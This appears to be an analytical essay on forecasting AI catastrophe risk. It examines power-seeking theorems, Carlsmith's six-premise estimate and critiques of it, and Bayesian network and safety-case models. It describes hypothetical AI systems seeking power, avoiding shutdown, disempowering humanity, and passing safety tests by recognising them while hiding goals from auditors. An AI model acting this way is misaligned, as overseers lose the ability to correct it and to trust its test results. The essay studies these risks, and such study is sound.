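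Real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank them all and predict what agents with random goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. Option Y lets the agent pick one outcome to have a probability of 1/2 and gives each of the others 1/6. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three prefers X, because X guarantees a good result and Y gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers Y, which raises its chance of getting that outcome from 1/3 to 1/2. We can't predict which option a random agent is more likely to prefer without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

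The prediction is stronger if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. An AI with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless the drawbacks are large or the alternative is already very good. The prediction is much weaker in a world of many rivals, where nobody can get such power.

### What does a proof change on the map?

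Before these theorems, a critic could object that people who expect AI to seek power are projecting human instincts onto machines. This no longer works as an undercut of the formal step, because nothing in the models resembles a human instinct. With a proof in place, that part of the map looks roughly like this:

- Claim: Many advanced AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity.
  - Proved: In models of a certain kind, most goals favour keeping options open.
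  - Assumption: Real AI systems choose well enough for the proof to apply to them.
  - Assumption: Counting goals is a fair guide to which goals training will produce.
  - Assumption: To keep their options open, these systems would have to take power from people.

The proof establishes one step of the argument, and critics can now attack the assumptions that connect it to the claim, as Thorstad (2026) does in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of ways of shuffling the values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. The same may be true of a system that learns its values from reasonably good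 training.

An advocate doesn't have to claim that training picks goals at random. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. It may be enough that developers can't be confident, before they deploy a system, that training has removed the tendency to seek power. But the argument then depends on how difficult alignment is, which the theorems don't address.

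Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has three states in the earlier example, there are five places to settle, and three-fifths of the shuffles favour Dreamland over the room. If real agents would behave this way, designers have an easy fix. If they would instead treat Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, the number of states does not predict their behaviour, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown fails too.

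The last assumption is a large one. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, let alone try to rule the world. He argues that the results on shutdown mostly support a different premise, that people couldn't simply switch off a system already intent on taking over. Tarsney agrees that one agent can have power without reducing another's. In a group of friends who would each accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, for example, everyone has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open exactly when disempowering others is a convergent goal. The room example can't answer that question because it includes only one agent. A model that could answer it would have to include people who can lose power and resist, which would make it much harder to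 solve.

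## What happens when the premises are multiplied as probabilities?

Nobody can prove most of the premises in the AI catastrophe case, but anyone can say how likely they find them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a percentage for each of six claims about the world by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand the effects of gaining and keeping power. (65%)
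2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. (80%)
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. (40%)
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
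6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. (95%)

Each percentage assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the chance that all six are true is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

Carlsmith explains what could make each premise false. The second could fail if companies do most work with collections of specialized programs that don't plan. The third could fail because training that penalizes visible power-seeking might prevent much of it, and ordinary tests might catch much of what remains. He expects weaker systems to cause alarming incidents before the fourth could come true. The fifth requires far more harm than the fourth, whose threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

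He asks readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. These figures are one person's estimates from 2021 and 2022.

### What has changed since 2021

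The AI systems of late 2026 solve open problems in mathematics, write software, and work for long stretches as agents that make and carry out plans. They meet the planning condition, and they meet or come close to the capability condition for some of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. It is harder to observe how well they understand the effects of gaining power. Even so, few people could now defend a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such a system by 2070.

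This has a limited effect on the total. Raising the first premise to 95% without changing the others gives 7.5%. Even if the first two premises were certain, the total would be 9.9%. To get above 10%, Carlsmith must therefore have raised the probability of at least one later premise or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit his list.

The later percentages may change, however. They average over all the times the technology could arrive up to 2070, and an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. Yudkowsky's co-author Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), gives humanity much better odds if AI as capable as people arrives after 2070. Anyone who agrees that more time helps should raise the probabilities of some later premises if they learn that the technology is coming early.

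The second premise is about whether there will be strong incentives to build systems that meet all three conditions in the first premise. Yudkowsky later misdescribed it as an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents, an estimate that would look absurd today. Another forum user, who also thinks Carlsmith's estimate is seriously wrong, would put this premise at only 90% or 95%, because some other design might be more competitive.

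### What did the reviewers think?

Twelve people reviewed the report, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Tarsney, whose theorems support part of the case for power-seeking, estimated 3.5%.

Thorstad's total is so small mainly because he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. If he had used Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would have been about 0.7%. That is still well below 5%, but it is more than 30,000 times his actual estimate.

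Two reviewers can also reach the same total for opposite reasons, so their totals alone don't show how differently the same news should affect them. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both estimated about 2%. Wallace gave the first premise only 10%, but thought a trillion dollars of damage was 95% likely if the first three premises were true. The anonymous reviewer put the same two probabilities at 90% and 10%. If both accepted that the first premise is true and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, and the anonymous reviewer's to only about 2.5%.

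The later Analytica model, which lets users enter their own figures for the six premises, gives a median of 9.15% for the reviewers, well above the median of their twelve overall estimates, which lies between 2% and 3.5%. The model probably multiplies the median answers to each premise, which gives a result of about 9%. Reviewers who were very doubtful about one premise were often not doubtful about the others, so using medians removes most of the doubts that made individual totals small.

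Some reviewers were reluctant to accept the decomposition at all, and the model leaves their results blank. Soares used a shorter version from Carlsmith's appendix. It has three premises: that people can build these systems, that building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive, and that misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

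Most of this gap comes from the last premise. Replacing Carlsmith's figure for that premise with Soares's 95%, and keeping the other two, would raise Carlsmith's total to about 22%. Replacing only the figure for the first premise would raise it to 6%. Soares expects that an AI that thinks well enough could design tiny machines that kill everyone at once, and thinks that being 90% of the way to such a design would give it far less than 90% of the power. Carlsmith replied that aeroplanes began by flying a few hundred feet and improved gradually. He also finds sudden takeover scenarios harder to construct without nanotechnology or biotechnology.

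The two sets of numbers don't apply to exactly the same claims, though. Soares says that he used his own idea of a dangerous AI system, which is broader than Carlsmith's, and that this may explain some of their apparent disagreement.

### What did the superforecasters think?

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, recommended a $231,000 contract for the company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and updated their answers. The table compares their final medians, from May 2023, with Carlsmith's original figures.

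| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build the systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

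The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises, multiplied together, are about twice Carlsmith's. Given those premises, Carlsmith thought it 26% likely that misaligned systems would cause the damage and go on to disempower humanity, while the superforecasters' medians imply little more than 1%. The two sides disagree much more about whether people would contain a misaligned system than about whether anyone would build one.

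Carlsmith considers the sixth premise largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record counts for less than it does on the others. Someone might accept that AI systems will take over but think they would use the future well. But even if the superforecasters had given this premise 95%, the product of their probabilities would still have been only about 0.5%.

Carlsmith changed his mind only a little. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and wasn't sure how far to trust a record built on shorter-term questions. And he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his.

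Some of the superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave an 80% chance that people would be able to build Carlsmith's systems by 2070, but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. The definitions differ, so this isn't a contradiction, but Carlsmith doubts that they differ enough to explain the gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

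### The multiple-stage fallacy

The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their answers on the individual premises. Part of the reason may be that the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' products. But a single reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, also gave an overall estimate (65%) higher than the product of his six figures (44%). Either he had in mind catastrophes that the premises leave out, or breaking the question into parts had made his answers too low.

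Yudkowsky calls the second kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* also describes, is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

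The markets' probabilities were higher because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. The *multiple stage fallacy* entry concedes that Silver's low forecast may have been reasonable in advance. Silver's mistake was to keep the chance of passing the last stages at 50% even assuming Trump had passed the earlier ones.

Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's list of three errors, the first of which is failing to condition each probability on the earlier steps. Suppose the marbles in a bag are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance of drawing ten blue marbles is one in three, because if the first is blue, the rest must be. Someone who ignored this and multiplied ten probabilities of one in three would get about one in 59,000.

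A second error is to avoid extreme probabilities. If a claim is 90% likely and someone divides it into 24 steps, the steps must average about 99.6% each. A person who is uncomfortable going above 95% for any step will get a total of at most 29%. The third error is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

Carlsmith anticipated all three. He used conditional probabilities, but admits that it may be hard to properly imagine the earlier premises having come true. He also tried versions of the argument that have fewer premises or describe a good outcome instead of a bad one, and made his figures consistent across them. He says this is only a modest check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

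On the third error, he agrees that his total is a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for cases the premises leave out, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Researchers at a workshop on the Analytica model found another gap in the fourth premise. A system might take over without first causing a trillion dollars of damage, either by manipulation and economic pressure or because people hand it power legitimately. Readers who think such a takeover is likely would need to add more than a point or two.

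The workshop also found the third premise difficult to use. Even if alignment is hard, careful developers may have some aligned systems that help stop the misaligned ones. Few people can reliably estimate the fourth premise in their heads, because they have to average over worlds with many aligned systems, worlds with none, and worlds in which an earlier accident has already frightened governments into acting.

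### In defence of multiplying

None of this shows that the multiplication is wrong. For any three claims,

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*).

This is true whatever the claims are and however strongly they depend on one another. If the result is too low, at least one of the numbers is too low or the claims leave out some of the ways the outcome could happen, and a critic can say which.

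Estimating the conclusion directly can also mislead people. Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises may hide how many things have to happen. Van Gelder's *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the apparently common mistake of failing to multiply probabilities along a chain of independent events. Events that are each likely may be unlikely to all happen, as with Bensinger's three defaults.

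A decomposition also makes it easier to see why a forecast went wrong. Silver's critics could find the mistake because he had published his stages. If he had published only "2%", they would have known only that the forecast looked bad in hindsight.

### Should survival be the chain?

The choice of which conditions to multiply also matters. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith, for whom a catastrophe requires that six conditions all hold, with Soares, for whom any one of several conditions is enough. On Soares's view, survival requires many conditions to hold, because people have to get many things right.

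If the probabilities are consistent, the two framings give the same answer, since the chance of survival is one minus the chance of catastrophe. People's estimates are rarely that consistent, and a reluctance to give high probabilities can make someone look optimistic under one framing and pessimistic under the other. Suppose someone never gives any step more than 80%. If catastrophe needs six steps, they can't put its probability above 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If survival needs six steps, they can't put survival above about 26%, so they must put catastrophe at about 74% or more.

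Eli Lifland, a reviewer whose own estimate was 30%, thought Carlsmith's framing encouraged low numbers for this reason. He would have preferred to ask how humanity reaches a state where the danger is over, not just how it avoids a particular disaster. When many companies and governments can build dangerous systems, stopping one of them doesn't end the danger.

But a chain of requirements for survival can also leave out possibilities. Humanity got through the Cold War without first securing a lasting guarantee against nuclear war. People might survive AI in a similar way, through partly reliable systems, some luck and a series of unplanned repairs. A list of problems that humanity must solve in advance omits this possibility, just as Carlsmith's list omits a quiet takeover.

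The framing therefore reflects a belief about what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent catastrophe. Someone who expects ordinary incentives to correct most failures tends to ask what has to go wrong, while someone who expects those incentives to push developers towards disaster asks what has to go right. Estimating the risk both ways and looking for the step where the estimates first differ would at least show people which belief they are relying on.

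### Does uncertainty make the risk smaller?

All these calculations use a single number for each premise, although hardly anyone is sure that the right figure is 40% rather than 30% or 60%. In the essay "Dissolving AI Risk", a forum user called Froolow tried to correct this by replacing each of Carlsmith's six numbers with a spread of possible values, and found that the estimated risk fell.

A case with two premises shows why. Suppose someone gives each premise 50%, so that the product is 25%. They then admit that they are unsure, and that after more research they are equally likely to settle on 10% or 90% for each premise, independently of the other. There are four equally likely results:

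- 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%
- 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%
- 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%
- 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

Admitting uncertainty in this way has lowered the median from 25% to 9%, but the mean is still (1 + 9 + 9 + 81) / 4 = 25%, so a catastrophe is no less likely. Someone who has to decide before doing the research should use the mean, because the one case in four with a risk of 81% offsets the three lower ones.

The Analytica model shows the same pattern with Carlsmith's figures. Widening the spread around each one lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. The model's makers also pointed out that the effect reverses if the probabilities being multiplied are those of the steps needed for survival. Greater uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival, so the world seems more dangerous. Because the direction of the effect depends on how the argument is worded, the effect can't be much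 evidence about AI.

(The mean stays the same only if the uncertainties are independent. If both premises in the example would turn out to be 10% or both 90%, the mean would be 41%.)

Froolow's title alludes to an earlier paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. Like Froolow, they replaced single numbers with probability distributions in a long multiplication. In their case the effect was real, because they were asking how likely it is that we are alone, and that probability can be large even if the average number of civilizations is high. People making decisions about AI don't need to know how likely it is that the risk is below some threshold, unless they are asking what more research might reveal.

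The spread is useful for that purpose. In the example, research has a three in four chance of lowering the estimate below 10% and a one in four chance of raising it to 81%. If the same money could pay for either research or precautions that make sense only at 81%, it may be better to do the research first.

Another forum user praised Froolow's idea but objected that it works best for a model as conjunctive as Carlsmith's, and mentioned several arguments in which any one of many failures would be fatal. Froolow answered that these were strong philosophical arguments but nobody had turned them into a model that could be calculated. Froolow found it strange that a community so concerned about AI put so little pressure on people to draw their models. That is a reasonable complaint about the advocates, but it doesn't make the median the right number to use.

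### What if the whole calculation is wrong?

A person can be unsure of each premise and also doubt the whole exercise. Carlsmith has two reasons to doubt his own. Detailed stories about the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also talks about AI mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for this kind of doubt. Their method uses the same formula as Herrington and colleagues' tree, but splits the cases by whether the calculation is reliable.

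Suppose the calculation gives 5%, there is a 70% chance that it is sound, and the risk is 1% if it isn't. The overall risk is then 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.038, or 3.8%. "Sound" here means that the calculation as a whole is sensible, with suitable premises and numbers. The 5% already includes the chance that an individual premise is false.

Doubting the argument doesn't necessarily lower the estimate. If Carlsmith's reasoning fails, AI might still cause a catastrophe in one of the other ways AI Impacts lists, such as helping people develop terrible weapons. If the risk in that case were 10%, the total would be 6.5%.

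The formula matters most when a calculation gives a tiny number. Thorstad's six premises imply a risk of 0.00002%. If there were a 1% chance that this calculation was badly wrong, and a 1% risk in that case, the overall risk would be about 0.01%, or 500 times as high. Almost all of that risk would come from the possibility of error.

This reasoning is easy to misuse. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, describes an argument that even 99% confidence in a model with low stakes shouldn't reassure anyone, because a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high on average. But someone still has to justify both the 1% and the risk if the model is wrong, because neither number comes from the calculation. A person who can't say why they chose 1% rather than 0.001% has made the disagreement harder to examine.

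Readers may also count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith says he had already tried to allow roughly for his general doubts when he chose the six percentages, so a reader who multiplies his 5% by 0.7 because long arguments are often wrong may be repeating a discount. The Analytica model avoids this by taking such doubts as separate inputs, each with its own weight.

### A more recent survey, with a different question

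Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give more recent estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

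The average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI was about 17% if organizations and governments carried on as they were, and about 9% if they added practical, cost-effective precautions. For dangerous capabilities, which include deception and weapons design, the averages were about 22% and 12%.

These numbers look higher than Carlsmith's, even though they cover only five years, but "catastrophic" means something much milder here. A risk qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, so an AI accident with similar financial losses would count. Carlsmith's fourth premise sets a damage threshold ten times as high, and his argument has two more steps after that. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments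 with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts had put themselves forward, and each rated only risks in areas they knew, which may be the risks that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The experts also disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

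Even with precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm. If the risks were independent, 5% each would imply about a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of at least one such catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that a catastrophe is likely, because they didn't ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the resulting deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the calculation would treat the same disaster as two independent risks.

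## What does a Bayesian network add to a chain of premises?

Each of Carlsmith's six percentages assumes that the earlier premises are true, so together they form a chain. A chain can allow for dependence between premises, but it doesn't show where the dependence comes from. It also doesn't help someone who learns that a premise is false, or who wants to reason backwards from an event to its cause.

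A Bayesian network can do these things. Each uncertain claim is a node, and an arrow runs to it from every claim that it directly depends on. Those claims are its parents. A conditional probability table gives the node's probability for each combination of its parents' values, and the arrows never form a loop. Suppose the claim that someone deploys a misaligned system has two parents, the difficulty of alignment and the care that developers take:

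| Alignment | Developers | Chance that someone deploys a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Rushed | 90% |
| Hard | Careful | 60% |
| Easy | Rushed | 60% |
| Easy | Careful | 10% |

If alignment is 50% likely to be hard, and developers are 50% likely to rush whether or not it is, the four rows are equally likely. The chance of a misaligned system is then the average of the chances listed in those rows, 55%.

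Now suppose someone deploys one. The two "hard" rows contribute 150 of the table's 220 percentage points, so the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 150/220, or 68%. If we then learn that the developers rushed, the probability falls to 90/150, or 60%, because haste partly explains the deployment. If they were careful, it rises to 60/70, or 86%. Revising probabilities in this way is called updating. Carlsmith's chain has no numbers for most of these cases because it covers only the path on which every premise is true.

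### One factor behind six premises

Take six premises, each 50% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But suppose they share a parent that nobody has listed, such as whether governments and companies ignore warnings. If this hidden factor is present, each premise is 90% likely, and if it is absent, each is 10% likely. The factor itself is 50% likely, so each premise still has a probability of 50%. The chance that all six are true is now

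0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%,

or 17 times as high.

A chain can give the same answer if it uses the right conditional probabilities, which are about 50%, 82%, 89%, 90%, 90% and 90% and multiply to 26.6%. A very careful person might produce them without drawing a network, but the network makes it easier to see why the second figure is 82%. If the first premise is true, the hidden factor is 90% likely, so the second premise has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

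The network also shows what to investigate. Someone would put the chance that all six premises are true at 53% if they learned that the factor was present, and at one in a million if they learned that it was absent. The factor may therefore be the crux, even though it isn't one of the premises.

Dependence can also make the conclusion less likely. Alarming accidents, for example, might suggest that alignment is hard but also frighten governments into acting. If a factor raises one premise to 90% and lowers another to 10%, and its absence does the reverse, both are true only 9% of the time. Two independent premises at 50% would give 25%.

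Without information about how the premises depend on each other, their separate probabilities may leave the probability that all of them are true very uncertain. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses a standard formula for the lowest possible probability that *n* claims are all true. It is the sum of their probabilities minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative. The highest possible value is the probability of the least likely claim. Six premises at 50% could therefore all be true with any probability from 0% to 50%. At 95% each, the range is 70% to 95%, so dependence matters much less when the premises are nearly certain.

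In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe that published attempts to quantify AI risks tend to overlook dependence. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Their example is that an AI system useful for writing malware is probably also useful for avoiding detection.

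### Where does an objection go?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the philosopher John Pollock with the distinction between rebutting and undercutting. *Justification and Defeat* gives the example of an object that looks red. Its looking red is a reason to think that it is red, but not if red lights are shining on it. The object would look red under those lights whatever its colour, so they undercut the reason without showing that the object is some other colour.

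In a network, an undercut of this kind is an extra parent of the evidence. Suppose a system is 50% likely to be aligned, and an aligned system passes a safety test 95% of the time. A misaligned system passes 20% of the time if it can't tell that it is being tested, and 95% of the time if it can. Auditors can also look inside the system, and they report a hidden goal in 60% of misaligned systems and, by mistake, in 6% of aligned ones.

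| What someone learns | Place in the network | Probability that the system is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 50% |
| It passed, and couldn't recognize the test | Evidence: an arrow from "aligned" to the test result | 83% |
| It passed, but could recognize the test | Undercut: a second arrow into the test result | 50% |
| It passed without recognizing the test, but auditors report a hidden goal | Rebuttal: an arrow from "aligned" to the audit result | 32% |

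The undercut returns the probability to its starting value, and the rebuttal lowers it below that value. A partial undercut removes only some of what the test added. If the system is 50% likely to recognize the test, a pass raises the probability to 62%. An abstract argumentation framework would represent all these objections with the same kind of arrow.

Pollock opposed a probabilistic treatment of argument strength. Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* answers Pollock's concerns and represents reasons, defeaters and strength within standard probability theory.

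In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007) use probability to explain why arguments of the same form can differ in strength. The argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Textbooks classify it as a fallacy, but Hahn and Oaksford argue that its strength depends on its content. For example, someone might argue that a system has no hidden goal because auditors have found none. Suppose a hidden goal was 50% likely before the audit, and the auditors never raise false alarms. If they find 90% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the probability to 9%. If they find 10%, a clean result lowers it only to 47%. Two people who disagree about whether a clean result is reassuring may disagree about how likely the auditors are to find a hidden goal, and a Bayesian network includes that probability.

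In *From Arguments to Constraints on a Bayesian Network*, Bex and Renooij propose a method that could partly automate turning an argument map into a network. They point out that the people who know a subject often lack the mathematics to build a network, while those who can build one don't know the subject. Their method derives constraints from structured arguments, which can be used to check a network for the same problem but still allow many possible values for its probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby add that an argument tree doesn't represent the dependencies among its subclaims, so a person who understands the subject has to supply them.

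### The price of the extra detail

A node with *k* two-valued parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, which is 4 for two parents, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Few experts could give a thousand considered answers about one claim. Many of the questions would also be strange, such as how likely a takeover is if six particular safeguards fail and four others work.

The network with one hidden factor needs only 13 probabilities, one for the factor and two for each of the six premises, whereas a table of every combination of the premises would need 63. A noisy-or model also reduces the number of probabilities needed. It gives each parent its own chance of causing the outcome and assumes that the parents act independently, so ten routes to catastrophe need only ten numbers. If all ten routes are open and each has a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe, the overall chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. But this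 brings back the assumption of independence that the network was supposed to remove.

The ban on loops is also a problem for the AI case. More capable systems may frighten governments into regulating them, which would slow progress and reduce the fear. A standard network can't represent this loop. A modeller can make separate copies of each node for 2027, 2028 and so on, but then has to estimate probabilities for every copy.

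### From the Cottier–Shah diagram to MTAIR

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of important disagreements about AI alignment and how they relate. Two years later, the MTAIR project began publishing a larger version in a sequence of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. The project aimed to map the debate's hypotheses and cruxes, and to turn the map into software that could calculate with probabilities. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, and some of the team worked as volunteers.

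The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes the map's modules. The first covers analogies, such as human evolution, and general beliefs about intelligence. Others cover the possible paths to high-level machine intelligence, how quickly it would improve, and whether training might produce a system with goals of its own. The last modules cover how safety research could help and what failure would look like. An arrow in the map means that information about one node is relevant to another, whether or not the first causes the second.

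In the map, the speed of AI progress is a shared parent, meaning that it affects more than one other variable. Fast progress makes misalignment more likely because it leaves less time to notice and correct misbehaviour. It also widens the gap between the leading AI project and its rivals, which makes it more likely that one project could overpower everyone else. A chain of premises would list these as two separate steps without showing their common cause, so a reader who changed their mind about the speed of progress would have to remember to revise both.

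The map also has routes to disaster that don't depend on some of the usual premises. In one, every AI system does what its owners want, but the owners compete so fiercely that they destroy most of what people value. Proving that alignment is easy would rule out several routes, but not this one.

The team admitted that this part of the map was too binary. It left out the possibilities that people might lose control for a while and then recover, and that some advanced systems might be aligned while others aren't.

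The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and run simulations to calculate how likely each failure was. They also hoped readers' comments on the posts would serve as a form of expert elicitation. But the project's 2023 quantitative model used Carlsmith's six premises and the figures his reviewers had already given, instead of filling in the big map.

### What the Analytica model does

The 2023 model, built in Analytica, has about 150 objects. One part calculates an "inside view", an estimate based on the steps that would lead to catastrophe. Another collects "outside views", which compare the AI case with other cases of a similar kind. There are five comparisons:

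- Humans displaced other species, so a more intelligent "species" might displace humans.
- Earlier predictions of human extinction have often been wrong.
- It would be surprising if this were the most important century in history, although rapid economic growth is a reason to think it might be.
- Forecasts that nobody can check against results along the way have a poor record.
- People often overestimate how much a new technology will change the world.

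Users rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the outside arguments alone support a prediction of catastrophe. They then choose a weight for the inside view, while the outside view's weight is fixed at 1. If the inside view has a weight of 3 and an estimate of 5%, and the outside estimate is 1%, a weighted average would be (3 × 5% + 1%) / 4, or 4%.

A weighted average is easy to understand, but a Bayesian network combines evidence differently. Suppose a claim starts at 10%, and each of two independent clues would raise it to 25% on its own. Together they raise it to 50%, while an average of the two results would stay at 25%. Averaging makes sense if the two views represent rival experts, as the model's makers describe them, but not if each view is based on evidence that the other lacks.

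The model also leaves out most of what made the earlier map interesting. Its makers say that the uncertainties about the six premises are probably correlated, but the calculation treats them as independent. Some arrows in the outside-view section are dashed, meaning that they should influence the user's thinking but don't affect the result. The speed of progress is no longer a shared parent of alignment and takeover, as it was on the map. The calculation is closer to Carlsmith's chain, with a spread around each number and a weighted average at the end, than to a full network.

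Besides the trouble with the third and fourth premises, participants in a workshop on the model found several parts that didn't fit their own picture of the risk, including the definition of a dangerous system. Carlsmith's first premise is about systems that plan, understand power and are very good at certain tasks, but most forecasts are about AGI, which people define by broad tests of human-level performance. A system could pass many of those tests without being able to outmanoeuvre people, so a forecast of AGI doesn't give the probability that the first premise is true.

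They also found "advanced capabilities" too vague and suggested splitting it into separate skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation and propaganda. The order in which these arrive could matter, but a list of six premises doesn't show the order of events within a premise. A system that understood its situation before it could plan well might make clumsy attempts at manipulation that served as a warning. One that was very capable but understood little might still take a single disastrous action, such as designing and releasing a biological weapon.

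Several participants wanted to split the third premise into how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also thought the focus on power-seeking systems left out disasters in which rapid change goes wrong without any system trying to take over. They recommended giving the outside view as much weight as the inside view, which was more than its default weight in the model.

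### Can anyone trust a number at the top of an argument tree?

Safety engineers have tried something similar with better evidence than the AI debate has. In several industries, a company that wants to operate a dangerous system writes a safety case, an argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these techniques for NASA. They repeated the proposers' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense.

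Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques, including three of the five based on Bayesian networks. One of those three was applied to an argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. The proposers were 85% confident that the list was complete, and the network gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, the network gave 90.0% confidence in safety, and when they lowered it to 0.1%, the network still gave 86.4%. Someone almost certain that the list is incomplete should not be 86% sure that the system is safe. The same test would apply to a map of the AI case, because its total depends on whether anyone has thought of all the ways AI could go wrong, or all the ways people could survive.

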